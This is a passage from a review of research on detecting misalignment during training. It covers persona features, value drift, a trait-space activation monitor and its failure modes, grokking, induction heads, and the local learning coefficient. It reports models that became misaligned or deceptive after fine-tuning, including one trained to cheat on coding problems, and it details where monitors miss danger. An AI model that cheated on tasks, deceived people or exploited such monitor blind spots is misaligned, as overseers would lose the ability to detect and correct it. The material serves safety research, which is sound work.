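*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) looked for the internal change behind this behaviour. The team ran GPT-4o's activations through a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, before and after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code, and ranked the features by how much their average activity rose on 44 test prompts. They then steered the model with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

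The strongest of these features responds to speech by morally questionable characters, so they named it "toxic persona". Steering towards it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Their explanation is that GPT-4o learned many characters, including nasty ones, from the text it first trained on. On this account, acting more like a nasty character makes the model more likely to give bad advice like that in the fine-tuning data, but also brings out the character's other habits. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four models with public weights. Steering a single feature could make a well-behaved model give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time, and could bring misaligned models almost back to normal.

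Wang and colleagues also found something like an early warning when they mixed bad examples into good data in different proportions. The toxic persona feature was already clearly more active when 5 per cent of the examples were bad, but misaligned answers appeared in the behavioural test only at 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code. Each mixture was a separate training run, so the results show that the feature becomes more active at a lower proportion of bad data, but not whether it would do so earlier within a single run.

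Their result for a model trained to cheat on coding problems may be more useful to an auditor, because reading the model's internals revealed a change that the main behavioural test for misalignment missed. The model scored zero on that test, but its toxic persona feature was more active than before, and other tests found that it had become more deceptive.

They call their own case relatively straightforward. They knew what misbehaviour to look for and could elicit it easily, and the fine-tuning was so short that they expected the model's representations to stay much the same.

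Chen and colleagues introduced a simpler tool for the same purpose, persona vectors, in 2025. Barez and colleagues describe the method as automatically turning a plain-language description of a trait, such as sycophancy or malice, into a direction in activation space. Changes in a model's character during fine-tuning correlated strongly with movement along the matching direction. Projecting the training data onto that direction before fine-tuning also identified examples that would instil the trait.

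### When values move in ordinary training

After a model's initial training on huge amounts of text, developers normally fine-tune it to improve it. They usually start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and then use preference optimisation, in which it learns from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. The model's values can also change during fine-tuning, and a developer who wants to catch the change needs to know when it happens.

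In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) put 550 questions on 11 contested topics to successive checkpoints of four Llama and Qwen models. They had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, opposed or neutral, and measured drift as the change in the probability of each stance. Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' stances quickly. When a small Llama model trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, its probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38, mostly within the first tenth of training. The same model became more supportive of immigration when it trained instead on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, although neither dataset's creators had set out to teach a view on the topic.

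Standard preference optimisation did much less. Bhatia and colleagues call its effect minimal, but some of their figures are larger than that suggests. One method raised the probability of a supportive answer on climate change by 0.27. They attribute the generally small effect to the data, because both answers in a typical pair express similar values. When they built pairs with opposite stances, a common method called direct preference optimisation (DPO) shifted support on immigration by 0.53.

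*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (2026) reports a clear effect from DPO in Olmo-3-7B, an open model whose developers published every training stage and dataset. It ranked 265 values by which prevailed in the model's answers to nearly 44,000 questions. Values related to safety rose during supervised fine-tuning and fell during DPO, while the final stage of reinforcement learning changed little. The two studies are compatible if the effect depends on how far the data push the model, whatever the training stage. A developer therefore has to keep monitoring the model after supervised fine-tuning.

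Part of Olmo's shift may be a change in how often it refuses. Many safety-related values call for refusing a request, so a model that refuses less will seem to have changed many values at once. The study's second set of questions, which don't invite refusals, weakened the link between refusals and apparent values but didn't remove it.

The same researchers tried to predict value changes in advance from the training data and the model's activations. They found that the predictions mostly correlated with the real changes, but call the results "somewhat inconclusive". Activations were most useful for narrow datasets. On a dataset of buggy code, comparing texts alone failed because the coding prompts look harmless, while using activations gave a moderate correlation.

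In another case, the method got the direction of the change wrong. The preferred answers were safer than the rejected ones but less safe than what Olmo would have written without this training, so training on them made the model less safe. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that activations from before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned a model's answers would be afterwards.

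### Seven readings at every checkpoint

Measuring a model's values from its answers means generating and grading many answers at every checkpoint. *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that reads activations instead and reserves the full behavioural test for suspicious checkpoints.

They start with the model before fine-tuning and choose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait they write five standing instructions that express it and five that contradict it, and pair each instruction with 30 questions. This produces 150 sets of activations on each side, all from one layer of the network, at the last token before the model answers. If h⁺ and h⁻ are the averages of the two sides, the direction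 for trait *t* is their difference, scaled to a length of 1:

dₜ = (h⁺ − h⁻) / ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖

The seven directions then stay fixed. Every ten training steps, the researchers run 115 neutral prompts through the current checkpoint, such as a question about favourite music or a request for advice about loneliness, and average the activations. If h(*k*) is the average at checkpoint *k*, the reading for each trait and its drift since the start are

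sₜ(*k*) = h(*k*) · dₜ and Δsₜ(*k*) = sₜ(*k*) − sₜ(0).

Suppose a toy network has three activations, which average (4, 2, 3) under harmless instructions and (1, 2, −1) under harmful ones. The difference is (3, 0, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the harmlessness direction, (0.6, 0, 0.8). If the neutral prompts average (2, 1, 2) before fine-tuning, the reading along this direction is 0.6×2 + 0.8×2 = 2.8. If they average (1, 1, 1) at a later checkpoint, the reading is 1.4 and the drift is −1.4. The model has moved towards the state that harmful instructions used to put it in. To compare different models, Nghiem and colleagues divide the drift by the length of the neutral prompts' original average, which is 3 here, giving −0.47.

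A regressor, a statistical model that predicts a number, estimates the rate of misaligned answers from the seven drifts. The main version is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The researchers fit one for each language model, using checkpoints from four calibration datasets. They had measured the true rate at each checkpoint by asking 72 open-ended questions and having GPT-4o grade the answers. The monitor raises an alarm if the predicted rate exceeds 6 per cent. With 72 gradable answers, that threshold falls between four and five misaligned answers, so a single answer can decide whether a checkpoint counts as dangerous.

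### What the error rates mean in practice

The monitor was tested on Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The three test datasets, none of them used for calibration, contained risky financial advice, subtle misinformation, and number sequences with sinister associations. Three runs for each combination of model and dataset made 36 runs and 468 checkpoints, of which 217 were dangerous and 251 safe. The monitor missed 4 of the dangerous checkpoints (1.8 per cent) and raised false alarms on 5 of the safe ones (2.0 per cent). These figures depend on the choice of regressor. With gradient boosting instead, the monitor missed 5 dangerous checkpoints and raised 29 false alarms.

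Of the main version's 218 alarms, 213 were correct. But nearly half of the checkpoints in this test were dangerous, a far higher proportion than a developer would ordinarily see. As with reverse inference from brain scans, most alarms would be wrong if the danger were rare. If one checkpoint in 1,000 were dangerous, the monitor would catch about 98 of the 100 dangerous ones among 100,000 checkpoints and raise about 2,000 false alarms, so fewer than 5 per cent of its alarms would be correct.

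Alarms on 2,100 of 100,000 checkpoints would be intolerable if each one automatically undid some training. They are much less of a problem if each one only triggers a behavioural test, as Nghiem and colleagues intend, because testing 2,100 checkpoints takes far less work than testing them all.

The false-alarm rate in harmless training may also be lower than 2 per cent. All five false alarms came in runs that later crossed the threshold, and none in the 12 runs that stayed below it. However, those 12 runs all used the number sequences, and zero false alarms in their 156 checkpoints is consistent with a true rate of nearly 2 per cent.

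The monitor rarely raised an alarm before a run became dangerous. Of the 24 runs that crossed the danger threshold, the first alarm came before the crossing in 4, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in 4. The average lead was only 0.4 training steps, with checkpoints ten steps apart.

The monitor learned to predict the score on a behavioural test, so it can miss the same problems the test misses. Its signal doesn't depend entirely on that test's 72 questions, since it also agreed 96.4 per cent of the time with a separate safety test of 140 prompts, but that test was behavioural too.

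### Why the size of the drift is not enough

Fine-tuning moved the four models mostly along one axis in the space of seven traits. This axis accounts for 78.6 per cent of the variation between the calibration runs, and models that move along it become less harmless, less helpful and more power-seeking. A simpler monitor that tracked only movement along this axis missed 41 dangerous checkpoints instead of 4.

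Two Llama models moved almost exactly the same distance along the main axis during fine-tuning, but the one trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 4.0 per cent of the time and the one trained on subtle misinformation gave them 29.2 per cent of the time. Their readings on separate traits differed. In a hypothetical case with two traits, one model might lose 4 points of harmlessness and 1 of helpfulness, while another might lose 1 point of harmlessness and 4 of helpfulness. An axis that weights both traits equally gives each model a total loss of 5, although the first model's loss might be much more dangerous.

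Harmless training also moves activations. Nghiem and colleagues tested this by training each model on the same questions about extreme sports, once with reckless answers and once with sensible ones. Training on sensible answers moved Llama's activations 72 per cent as far as training on reckless ones did, but the monitor predicted a rate of misaligned answers only 21 per cent as high. No model trained on sensible answers gave misaligned answers more than 0.5 per cent of the time. In a longer harmless run of 626 steps, an alarm based only on distance along the main axis went off at about 69 per cent of checkpoints.

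The choice of directions matters too. Seven directions for qualities such as humour and formality missed 36.9 per cent of the dangerous checkpoints, and seven random ones missed 43.9 per cent. A single persona vector for evil missed only 3.7 per cent but raised false alarms on 25.5 per cent of the safe checkpoints. Sparse autoencoders also did badly, but these had only 256 features each, so the comparison doesn't show how well OpenAI's much larger one would do.

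Even so, each number should not be taken as a measurement of the trait it is named after. Using only honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility reproduced all the monitor's decisions, while using only harmlessness, helpfulness and power-seeking missed every dangerous Llama checkpoint. The traits that mattered most also differed between models.

*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* (2026) reports that a model encodes the same trait differently depending on its active persona. Trait directions, like the preference probe, may therefore become less accurate when the model leaves its default assistant persona. The monitor can tolerate some change in what a lower "harmlessness" reading means, because its regressor learned what readings from misaligned models look like.

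### When the monitor needs recalibrating

Although held out, the test datasets of risky financial advice and subtle misinformation resembled one of the calibration datasets, which consisted of bad medical advice. When Nghiem and colleagues left the medical dataset out of calibration and tested on it instead, the monitor missed 85 per cent of the dangerous checkpoints for Llama and all of them for Qwen and Gemma.

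The topic may not be the main reason. The monitor missed only 7.6 per cent of dangerous checkpoints in the advice datasets when it was calibrated on a wider set that included the reckless sports answers but no harmful advice. Removing the sports answers raised this to 68.0 per cent and left Qwen and Gemma with no dangerous checkpoints in their calibration data. A random forest averages outcomes from its calibration data, so it can't predict a rate higher than the highest one there. A developer therefore has to make some models misaligned on purpose before using this monitor.

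Other changes also worsened the monitor's calibration. Rewording the instructions that define the seven traits raised the share of missed checkpoints from 1.8 to 8.8 per cent. The main experiments used LoRA, which saves computation by training only a small addition to the network's weights. When the researchers trained all the weights instead, the same monitor missed about 22 per cent. It still ranked checkpoints well by danger, so the problem was mostly the threshold for flagging them.

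The monitor performed unpredictably on larger models. When calibrated on the four smaller models, it missed no dangerous checkpoints in Phi-4, which has 14 billion weights, but missed all 55 in a Qwen model of the same size. After recalibration on that Qwen model's data, it missed 9.

After recalibration, the monitor still failed when the model was already misaligned at the start. The formula measures change from the first checkpoint, so every model begins with a drift of zero, however badly it behaves. A developer would need another way to check that the starting model was aligned.

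All of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, models of at most 14 billion weights, and kinds of misalignment that researchers already knew how to produce and measure. Wang and colleagues showed that reinforcement learning can also cause emergent misalignment, but nobody has tested this monitor on models trained that way. Nghiem and colleagues say their claims do not cover hidden backdoors or models that recognise when they are being evaluated. They also did not test whether the seven directions would keep working as training made a model much more capable.

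### From an alarm to a correction

Barez and colleagues set out how a developer could act on readings like these while training is still under way:

1. Monitor a chosen quantity at every checkpoint.
2. Define its acceptable range in advance, and decide what to do if it leaves that range.
3. Intervene when it does, for instance by filtering the data or going back to an earlier checkpoint and resuming with different settings.
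4. Re-evaluate the model to check that the problem has gone and does not return as training continues.

They found no published system that runs this whole loop at scale, though researchers have demonstrated each step separately. The trait-space monitor covers the first step, and its 6 per cent threshold is a simple version of the second. For the third, a developer can steer along a persona vector during fine-tuning, which limits how much of the trait the model acquires, and can also retrain the model afterwards. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and retrained it on secure code. After 35 small training steps, only 0.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Retraining on correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5 per cent misaligned.

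The re-evaluation needs to be broader than the test that detected the problem. On a wider set of tests, some of that model's bad behaviours had still not returned to normal after 180 steps of retraining. The version retrained on health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so some of the original bad behaviour remained. The same caution applies to internal readings. If a developer steers against a direction and then checks the reading along the same direction, a low value may mean only that the intervention changed the reading.

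Choosing the quantity in advance may be harder still. Barez and colleagues note that nearly all the evidence for early internal warnings comes from researchers who identified the sign after training and then looked for it in saved checkpoints. A developer running the loop would have to choose the sign and its acceptable range before knowing what was going to change.

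## Sudden changes inside networks: modular addition and induction heads

In two well-studied cases, researchers know in detail what changed inside a network as it gained an ability. In one, a small network learns a kind of arithmetic called modular addition. In the other, language models form circuits called induction heads early in training. The main results date from 2022 and 2023, and later work has revised parts of both accounts.

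### Addition on a clock

In modular addition, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so on a twelve-hour clock 9 + 5 = 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add on a clock with 113 numbers. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and kept the rest for testing. The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the test pairs. Its accuracy on those climbed to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed jump from memorising to generalising "grokking".

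The finished network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. On a twelve-hour clock each step is 30°, so 9 becomes 270° and 5 becomes 150°. Together they make 420°, a full turn plus 60°, which is the position of 2.

The network represents the angles by their sines and cosines, which it combines using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

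sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*

The cosines of 270° and 150° are 0 and −0.87, and their sines are −1 and 0.5. The identities give a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87, so the angle of the sum is 60°. The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The right answer, 2, scores 1, but its neighbours 1 and 3 score almost as much, 0.87. So the network repeats the calculation at other frequencies, each with a different number of degrees per step. At 150° per step, 2 scores 1 again but 1 and 3 score −0.87. When the two scores are added, 2 has a total of 2, its neighbours have 0, and the next-highest answers, 12 and 4, have 1. The real network used five frequencies.

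To check this account, Nanda and colleagues kept only the ten directions in the activations that carry the sines and cosines for those frequencies. The network's loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, fell by half. When they removed those ten directions instead, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability.

### Gradual change before the jump

Once the researchers knew the five frequencies, they could look for them earlier in training. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change smoothly while a mechanism forms. The restricted loss is the network's loss when its output keeps only the five frequencies, so it falls as the new method starts to work. The excluded loss is the loss on training pairs when the output lacks those frequencies. It rises as the network starts relying on the new method for pairs it had memorised.

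Until epoch 1,400, the network memorised the training answers without using the five frequencies. The circuit formed between epochs 1,400 and 9,400. During this stage the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. From epoch 9,400 to 14,000, weight decay, a part of training that constantly shrinks the weights, removed the memorised answers. The test loss fell suddenly only in this cleanup stage, after the circuit had formed.

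An auditor who examined the network at epoch 1,400 could have correctly described it as a lookup table. Its poor results on test pairs would have seemed to confirm that description for the next 8,000 epochs, even though the description was becoming less accurate throughout.

In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) have since found a similar gap using a tool much like a probe. They took the activations of a simpler network, fitted a new output layer to them using only the training pairs, and tested it on the remaining pairs. Across 20 runs, the new layer reached 90 per cent accuracy more than 3,000 training updates before the network did. This is encouraging for anyone who wants early warning from a probe, but it is also another case where a probe can extract information that the network isn't yet using.

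The frequencies a network learns depend partly on chance. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes frequencies competing within each neuron, where the neuron's starting weights determine which one wins. A restricted loss built for one network's five frequencies could therefore miss the same algorithm in a network that started from different weights.

### Completing a repeated pattern

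Given the tokens A B C A B, a language model that can continue repeated patterns will predict C. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) traced this ability to a pair of attention heads in different layers. The first, a previous-token head, copies information about each token to the position after it, so C's position also carries a record of B. The second, the induction head, operates at the final B. It attends to the earlier position that carries a record of B, which is C's, and makes C a more likely prediction. The rule works for any tokens, including sequences that never appeared in training.

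The researchers followed 34 models through training. In those with more than one layer, induction heads formed in a narrow window, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, which for large models was perhaps the first 1 to 2 per cent of training. In the same window, the models became much better at in-context learning, which here means using earlier text to predict later text. The researchers measured this by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. This gap rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 and then stayed there. At a gap of 0.4, the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position. These changes appeared on the overall loss curve only as a small bump.

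To test whether induction heads cause in-context learning, Olsson and colleagues made the induction circuit easier to form. An attention head finds tokens by matching against their "keys", and the researchers let each head blend a token's key with that of the token before it. This does the previous-token head's job, so the circuit needs only one layer. One-layer models normally never develop much in-context learning, but with this change they did, and deeper models developed it earlier. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads also removed almost all in-context learning. For the large models, the evidence was mostly correlational.

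Later work suggests that induction heads matter less in large models than the 2022 paper proposed. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) studied 12 models and compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose activations encode the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. Removing function-vector heads badly damaged the models' ability to learn a task from ten examples. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads did about as much damage as removing random heads, provided the researchers kept the top function-vector heads. Much of the disagreement comes from using the name "in-context learning" for two abilities, because induction heads did matter more on the measure Olsson and colleagues used.

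Someone who interpreted one of these models after 2 billion tokens of training would have found predictions based on how often tokens occur, and no sign that the model would soon follow patterns in its prompt. Olsson and colleagues point out that this change matters for safety because a model that learns from its context can change its behaviour without further training. The new ability also made some predictions worse. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, "Mrs" is followed twice by "Dursley", so after the transition a model was worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter".

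### Old mechanisms that stay, go or change jobs

An early interpretation of a network can become incomplete or false, depending on whether the mechanism it described remains. A model that forms induction heads can still use what it learned about common words, so the old description is incomplete but mostly true. In modular addition, the old mechanism, a lookup table, coexisted with the new one for thousands of epochs and then disappeared, so a description of the network as a lookup table became false.

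Some new abilities later disappear. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained models to label handwritten characters. Each sequence included labelled examples of the character the model had to label, and every character kept the same label throughout training. A model could therefore answer correctly by copying the label from the examples or by remembering it, much as the mouse could earn its reward by heading for the cheese or for the corner. Tests with new labels showed that in-context learning appeared and then faded with much longer training, even as the training loss kept falling. The researchers call this, in a sense, the opposite of grokking, because the models gave up the more general solution. Penalising large weights seemed to prevent the fading.

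Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) analyzed a two-layer version of this system in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*. The model's final strategy was a hybrid that relied on memorizing the correct label but worked only if that label appeared somewhere in the context. The researchers then swapped the labels of the two examples in a sequence, so that context and memory gave opposite answers. The model's answers matched the context early in training and the memorized labels by the end.

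The new strategy still used the induction heads in the second layer. When the researchers put the final version of that layer into earlier checkpoints, the model's behavior changed little, except at the very start of training. The change was in the first layer, where heads had stopped attending to the previous token. An auditor who inspected only the second layer's weights would have missed a complete switch of strategy. That layer's activations did reveal the switch, but only on sequences where the two strategies led to different predictions.

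The label "induction head" can also become outdated in a large model. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads had started as induction heads, and never saw the reverse.

### Is the jump in the network or in the measurement?

Some sudden abilities may be artefacts of how researchers score them. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarises the best-known argument for this, by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo. Suppose a test counts a ten-digit answer as correct only if every digit is right. If a model's chance of getting each digit right rises from 50 to 80 to 95 per cent, its chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 0.1 to 11 to 60 per cent, so steady improvement looks like a sudden jump. Schaeffer and colleagues accepted that some jumps could still be real.

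At least some jumps still appear under a smoother measure. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two exam benchmarks by the probability that models gave to the correct answer. Performance still rose sharply once the training loss fell below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that models trained to add fell into two distinct groups, good and bad, even on a continuous score. However, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes a re-analysis of thousands of models on twelve benchmarks that found no sharp transition on any of them. But a benchmark averages over many skills, so its score can rise smoothly even if models learn each skill abruptly.

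Thresholds can't fully explain grokking, because test loss is continuous and also falls suddenly. They may matter more for the misalignment tests used during fine-tuning, where a grader marks each answer as misaligned or not. OpenAI's researchers saw their "toxic persona" feature become active before any misaligned answers appeared. Part of that gap in timing may have arisen because the feature's activation was measured on a continuous scale, while the answers were judged against a threshold.

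A real jump can also arise from parts that would improve smoothly on their own. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers with parts of the induction circuit fixed in their finished state from the start. They identified three interacting parts: passing on the previous token, matching it, and copying the answer. Copying improved smoothly when the other two were already in place, and matching more or less did too. When the network had to learn all three together, its performance plateaued and then improved suddenly.

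In a simplified version, the circuit has three parts, each with a strength between 0 and 1, and the circuit's strength is the product of the three. If every part is at 0.1, the circuit is at 0.001. If every part is at 0.5, it is at 0.125, and at 0.9 it is at about 0.73. Training also does little to strengthen any one part while the other two are weak, which prolongs the plateau.

Barez and colleagues explain the same experiments slightly differently, saying that many heads change gradually and their combined effect is sharp. The heads' contributions do add up. The trained network was about 98 per cent accurate with only its strongest induction head, and about as accurate with all the others instead. Yet a network that had only one such head throughout training still improved suddenly, so the interaction between parts seems to explain the jump better than the number of heads does. The redundancy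 could still mislead auditors, because removing any one of the weaker heads made almost no difference, so each would have looked unimportant.

### Knowing what to watch for

The internal change gave thousands of epochs of warning in modular addition but little or none with induction heads, which formed in the same window as the ability. Barez and colleagues describe two cases in between. Attention patterns that follow grammar appeared before a model did better on a grammar test, and circuits for recalling facts formed during a plateau in factual learning.

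Nobody could have used the warning in modular addition at the time, because Nanda and colleagues took their five frequencies from the finished network. They also acknowledge that their measures can't predict when the jump will come. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) tries to predict grokking from a more general statistic. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's refitted output layer also doesn't require knowledge of the finished circuit, but it needs the right answers, which are easy to supply for addition and much harder for a system's values.

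The adding network developed a better method for the task its developers had set, and the induction circuit gave models a new skill, but neither has values that could drift. The change in the character-labelling models is more like value drift, because they switched between strategies that gave the same answers throughout training and different answers outside it. But the researchers knew both strategies and could build sequences to tell them apart. A method for detecting value drift would have to work without that knowledge, so some researchers have turned to general measures of a network's complexity, such as the local learning coefficient.

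## The local learning coefficient as a training alarm

The local learning coefficient (LLC) is a central tool of developmental interpretability, which studies how a network's mechanisms form during training. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) compares studying finished networks to an autopsy, which can explain a problem only after it has happened. Kendiukhov hopes developers could instead watch training for precursors of unsafe behaviour and intervene before it forms.

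Researchers can use the LLC without knowing in advance which mechanism will form. They estimate one number at each checkpoint, look for periods when it rises, falls or levels off, and only then try to work out what the network was learning.

### What the coefficient measures

In a large network, a huge number of different weight settings fit the training data equally well but can behave very differently from one another on other data. The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how freely the weights can change from the setting that training found before the loss gets noticeably worse. The more freely they can change, the lower the LLC. Researchers regard a solution with a lower LLC as simpler because its weights don't have to be set as precisely.

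If a toy network has two weights, *u* and *v*, and its loss is *u*² + *v*², both weights must be close to zero for the loss to be small. The settings with a loss below a small tolerance ε form a disc of area πε, so making the tolerance 100 times stricter makes the disc 100 times smaller. If the loss is instead (*u* + *v*)², a rise in one weight can cancel a fall in the other, and the settings below the tolerance form a long strip whose width is proportional to √ε. Making the tolerance 100 times stricter then makes the strip only 10 times narrower.

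The volume of good settings shrinks roughly as ε^λ, and the exponent λ is the LLC. It is 1 for the disc and ½ for the strip, although both networks have two weights, so counting weights is a poor guide to how complex a network is. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory for models in which many settings compute the same function.

### When a better policy overtakes a simpler one

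The theory describes an idealised Bayesian learner, which spreads probability over all possible settings of the weights and shifts it as data arrive. The free energy *F* of a region of settings is minus the logarithm of its share of that probability, up to a constant, so the learner favours regions where *F* is low. Elliott and colleagues extended Watanabe's formula for *F* to reinforcement learning. With a lot of data, and leaving out smaller terms, it is

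*F* = *nG* + λ log *n*.

Here *n* is the number of episodes the learner has seen, and log is the natural logarithm. A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions. *G* is the policy's regret, the amount by which its average reward falls short of the best possible, and λ is its LLC. In ordinary supervised learning, the loss replaces the regret.

Compare a simple policy, with regret *G*₁ and coefficient λ₁, to a more complex policy that earns more reward, with *G*₂ and λ₂. Write δ*G* for *G*₁ − *G*₂ and δλ for λ₂ − λ₁, which are both positive. Subtracting one free energy from the other gives

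*F*₁ − *F*₂ = *n* δ*G* − δλ log *n*.

While this is negative, the learner favours the simple policy, even though it earns less. But *n* grows much faster than log *n*, so the complex policy eventually wins. The crossover comes at the number of episodes *n*\* where the two terms are equal:

*n*\* / log *n*\* = δλ / δ*G*.

With the illustrative values δλ = 10 and δ*G* = 0.1, the right-hand side is 100 and *n*\* is about 647. The change is abrupt because differences in free energy are differences in log probability. The difference is about −12 at 500 episodes, which gives odds of nearly 190,000 to 1 in favour of the simple policy, and about +13 at 800, which gives odds of more than 500,000 to 1 against it.

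Real networks instead learn by gradient descent, which moves a single setting of the weights a little at a time. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, calls it a central open question whether the theory predicts where gradient descent ends up. Elliott and colleagues therefore use the formula to make predictions, which they then test. They expected an agent's regret to stay level for long periods and then drop suddenly, with the LLC rising at each drop.

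### Stages in two small transformers

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, had already tried the LLC on a language model with about 3 million weights. They divided its training into five stages at the points where the LLC levelled off, then looked for matching changes in the network. In the first 900 steps, the model learned which token tends to follow which. By step 6,500 it had learned common phrases, and over the next two stages, up to step 17,000, it formed induction heads. The researchers found no significant change in the fifth stage.

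So the LLC can detect real developments that nobody has described in advance. But it can also fall, as it did during the first of the two stages in which the induction heads formed, for reasons the researchers don't fully understand.

Their second network learned to work out a numerical relationship from examples in its prompt. Late in training, it kept getting better on typical inputs but became worse on unusually large ones, and its LLC fell. An auditor would want to know that a system was becoming less reliable in unfamiliar situations, but an alarm that responded only to a rising LLC would have missed it.

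Hoogland and colleagues expect only large changes to show up in the LLC of a whole network. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) instead estimates the LLC of individual attention heads. With these estimates, the paper tracks the heads as they take on different roles and identifies a circuit that earlier work had missed.

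### A mouse that comes to seek the cheese

Unlike the two transformers, the agent that Elliott and colleagues studied had something much like a goal. It was a mouse in a simplified version of the cheese maze, an open 11×11 grid. The mouse starts on a random square and earns a reward for reaching the cheese, and the reward is smaller the longer it takes. In the main runs, the cheese was in the top left corner in 40 per cent of training episodes and on a random square in the other 60 per cent. The mouse and cheese can be arranged in only 14,520 ways, so the researchers could calculate the regret exactly.

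The mouse's policy went through three phases, with fairly quick transitions between them. The researchers estimated the LLC in 25 runs:

| Phase | What the mouse does | Mean LLC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goes up or left at random, wherever the cheese is | 28 | 6 |
| 2 | Heads for the top left corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
| 3 | Goes straight to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

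At each transition, regret fell sharply and the LLC rose, as the theory predicted. If training had stopped in the second phase, the mouse would have had much the same fault as the original maze agent.

Within the third phase, the LLC gradually fell in every run, although the policy and the regret barely changed. Elliott and colleagues think training was settling on simpler ways to represent the same policy. The LLC therefore carries information that the regret doesn't, but an alarm triggered by any change in the LLC would go off here even though the mouse's goal hadn't changed.

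A further test is more encouraging. The researchers estimated the LLC again using only episodes with the cheese in the corner, where a mouse heading for the corner and a mouse heading for the cheese both earn the maximum reward. The LLC still often spiked or suddenly changed slope at the switch from the second phase to the third. An auditor would like to have this kind of evidence of a new goal, because the reward can't distinguish the two goals in these episodes. However, these estimates varied much more than the first ones, both within and between runs, and the researchers already knew when each switch had happened.

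### Training with the cheese always in the corner

If the cheese is in the corner in every training episode, the mouse learns to seek the corner, as the original maze agent did. The crossover formula may explain why. Suppose the simple policy of heading for the corner loses 0.2 of the reward, on average, when the cheese is elsewhere. If the cheese is elsewhere in half of all episodes, δ*G* is 0.1 and the crossover comes at 647 episodes, as before. If it is elsewhere in 5 per cent, δ*G* is 0.01 and the crossover comes at about 9,100. If it is always in the corner, δ*G* is zero and the crossover never comes.

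The LLC would probably rise early in the bad run, when the mouse learned to go to the corner, since it tends to rise when an agent learns a more complex policy. After that there would be no second transition to detect. In the successful runs, the largest rise comes when the mouse starts going straight to the cheese, as its designers wanted. An alarm set to respond to that rise would therefore go off only in the successful runs.

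The mouse trained only on corner cheese never had the right goal, so a method that looks for change can't be expected to catch the problem. Even when a goal does change, the LLC doesn't indicate whether the change is for the better. The formula contains only the regret in training and the complexity of the policy, and neither depends on what the designers intended.

The theory may be more useful for guessing which wrong goals to look for. According to the formula, training can favor a much simpler policy over the intended one for a long time, even if the simpler policy has slightly more regret. Elliott and colleagues suggest that acquiring resources might be such a policy for an agent that trains on many different tasks, because one habit that helps with all of them may be simpler to represent than a separate policy for each. Their gridworld doesn't test this. If they are right, developers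 could add training episodes in which the simple policy fails, such as CoinRun levels with the coin in random places. This would raise δ*G* and make the crossover happen earlier.

### Estimates from a billion weights

Nobody can calculate the LLC of a large network exactly, so researchers estimate it by sampling. They start from the trained weights and take thousands of small steps that follow the loss downhill, with random noise added and a pull back towards the starting point. The estimate is the average increase in loss over its starting value, multiplied by a constant. In the gridworld, where regret replaces loss, the constant was 1,000, so an LLC of 329 means the sampled policies had on average about 0.33 more regret than the trained one.

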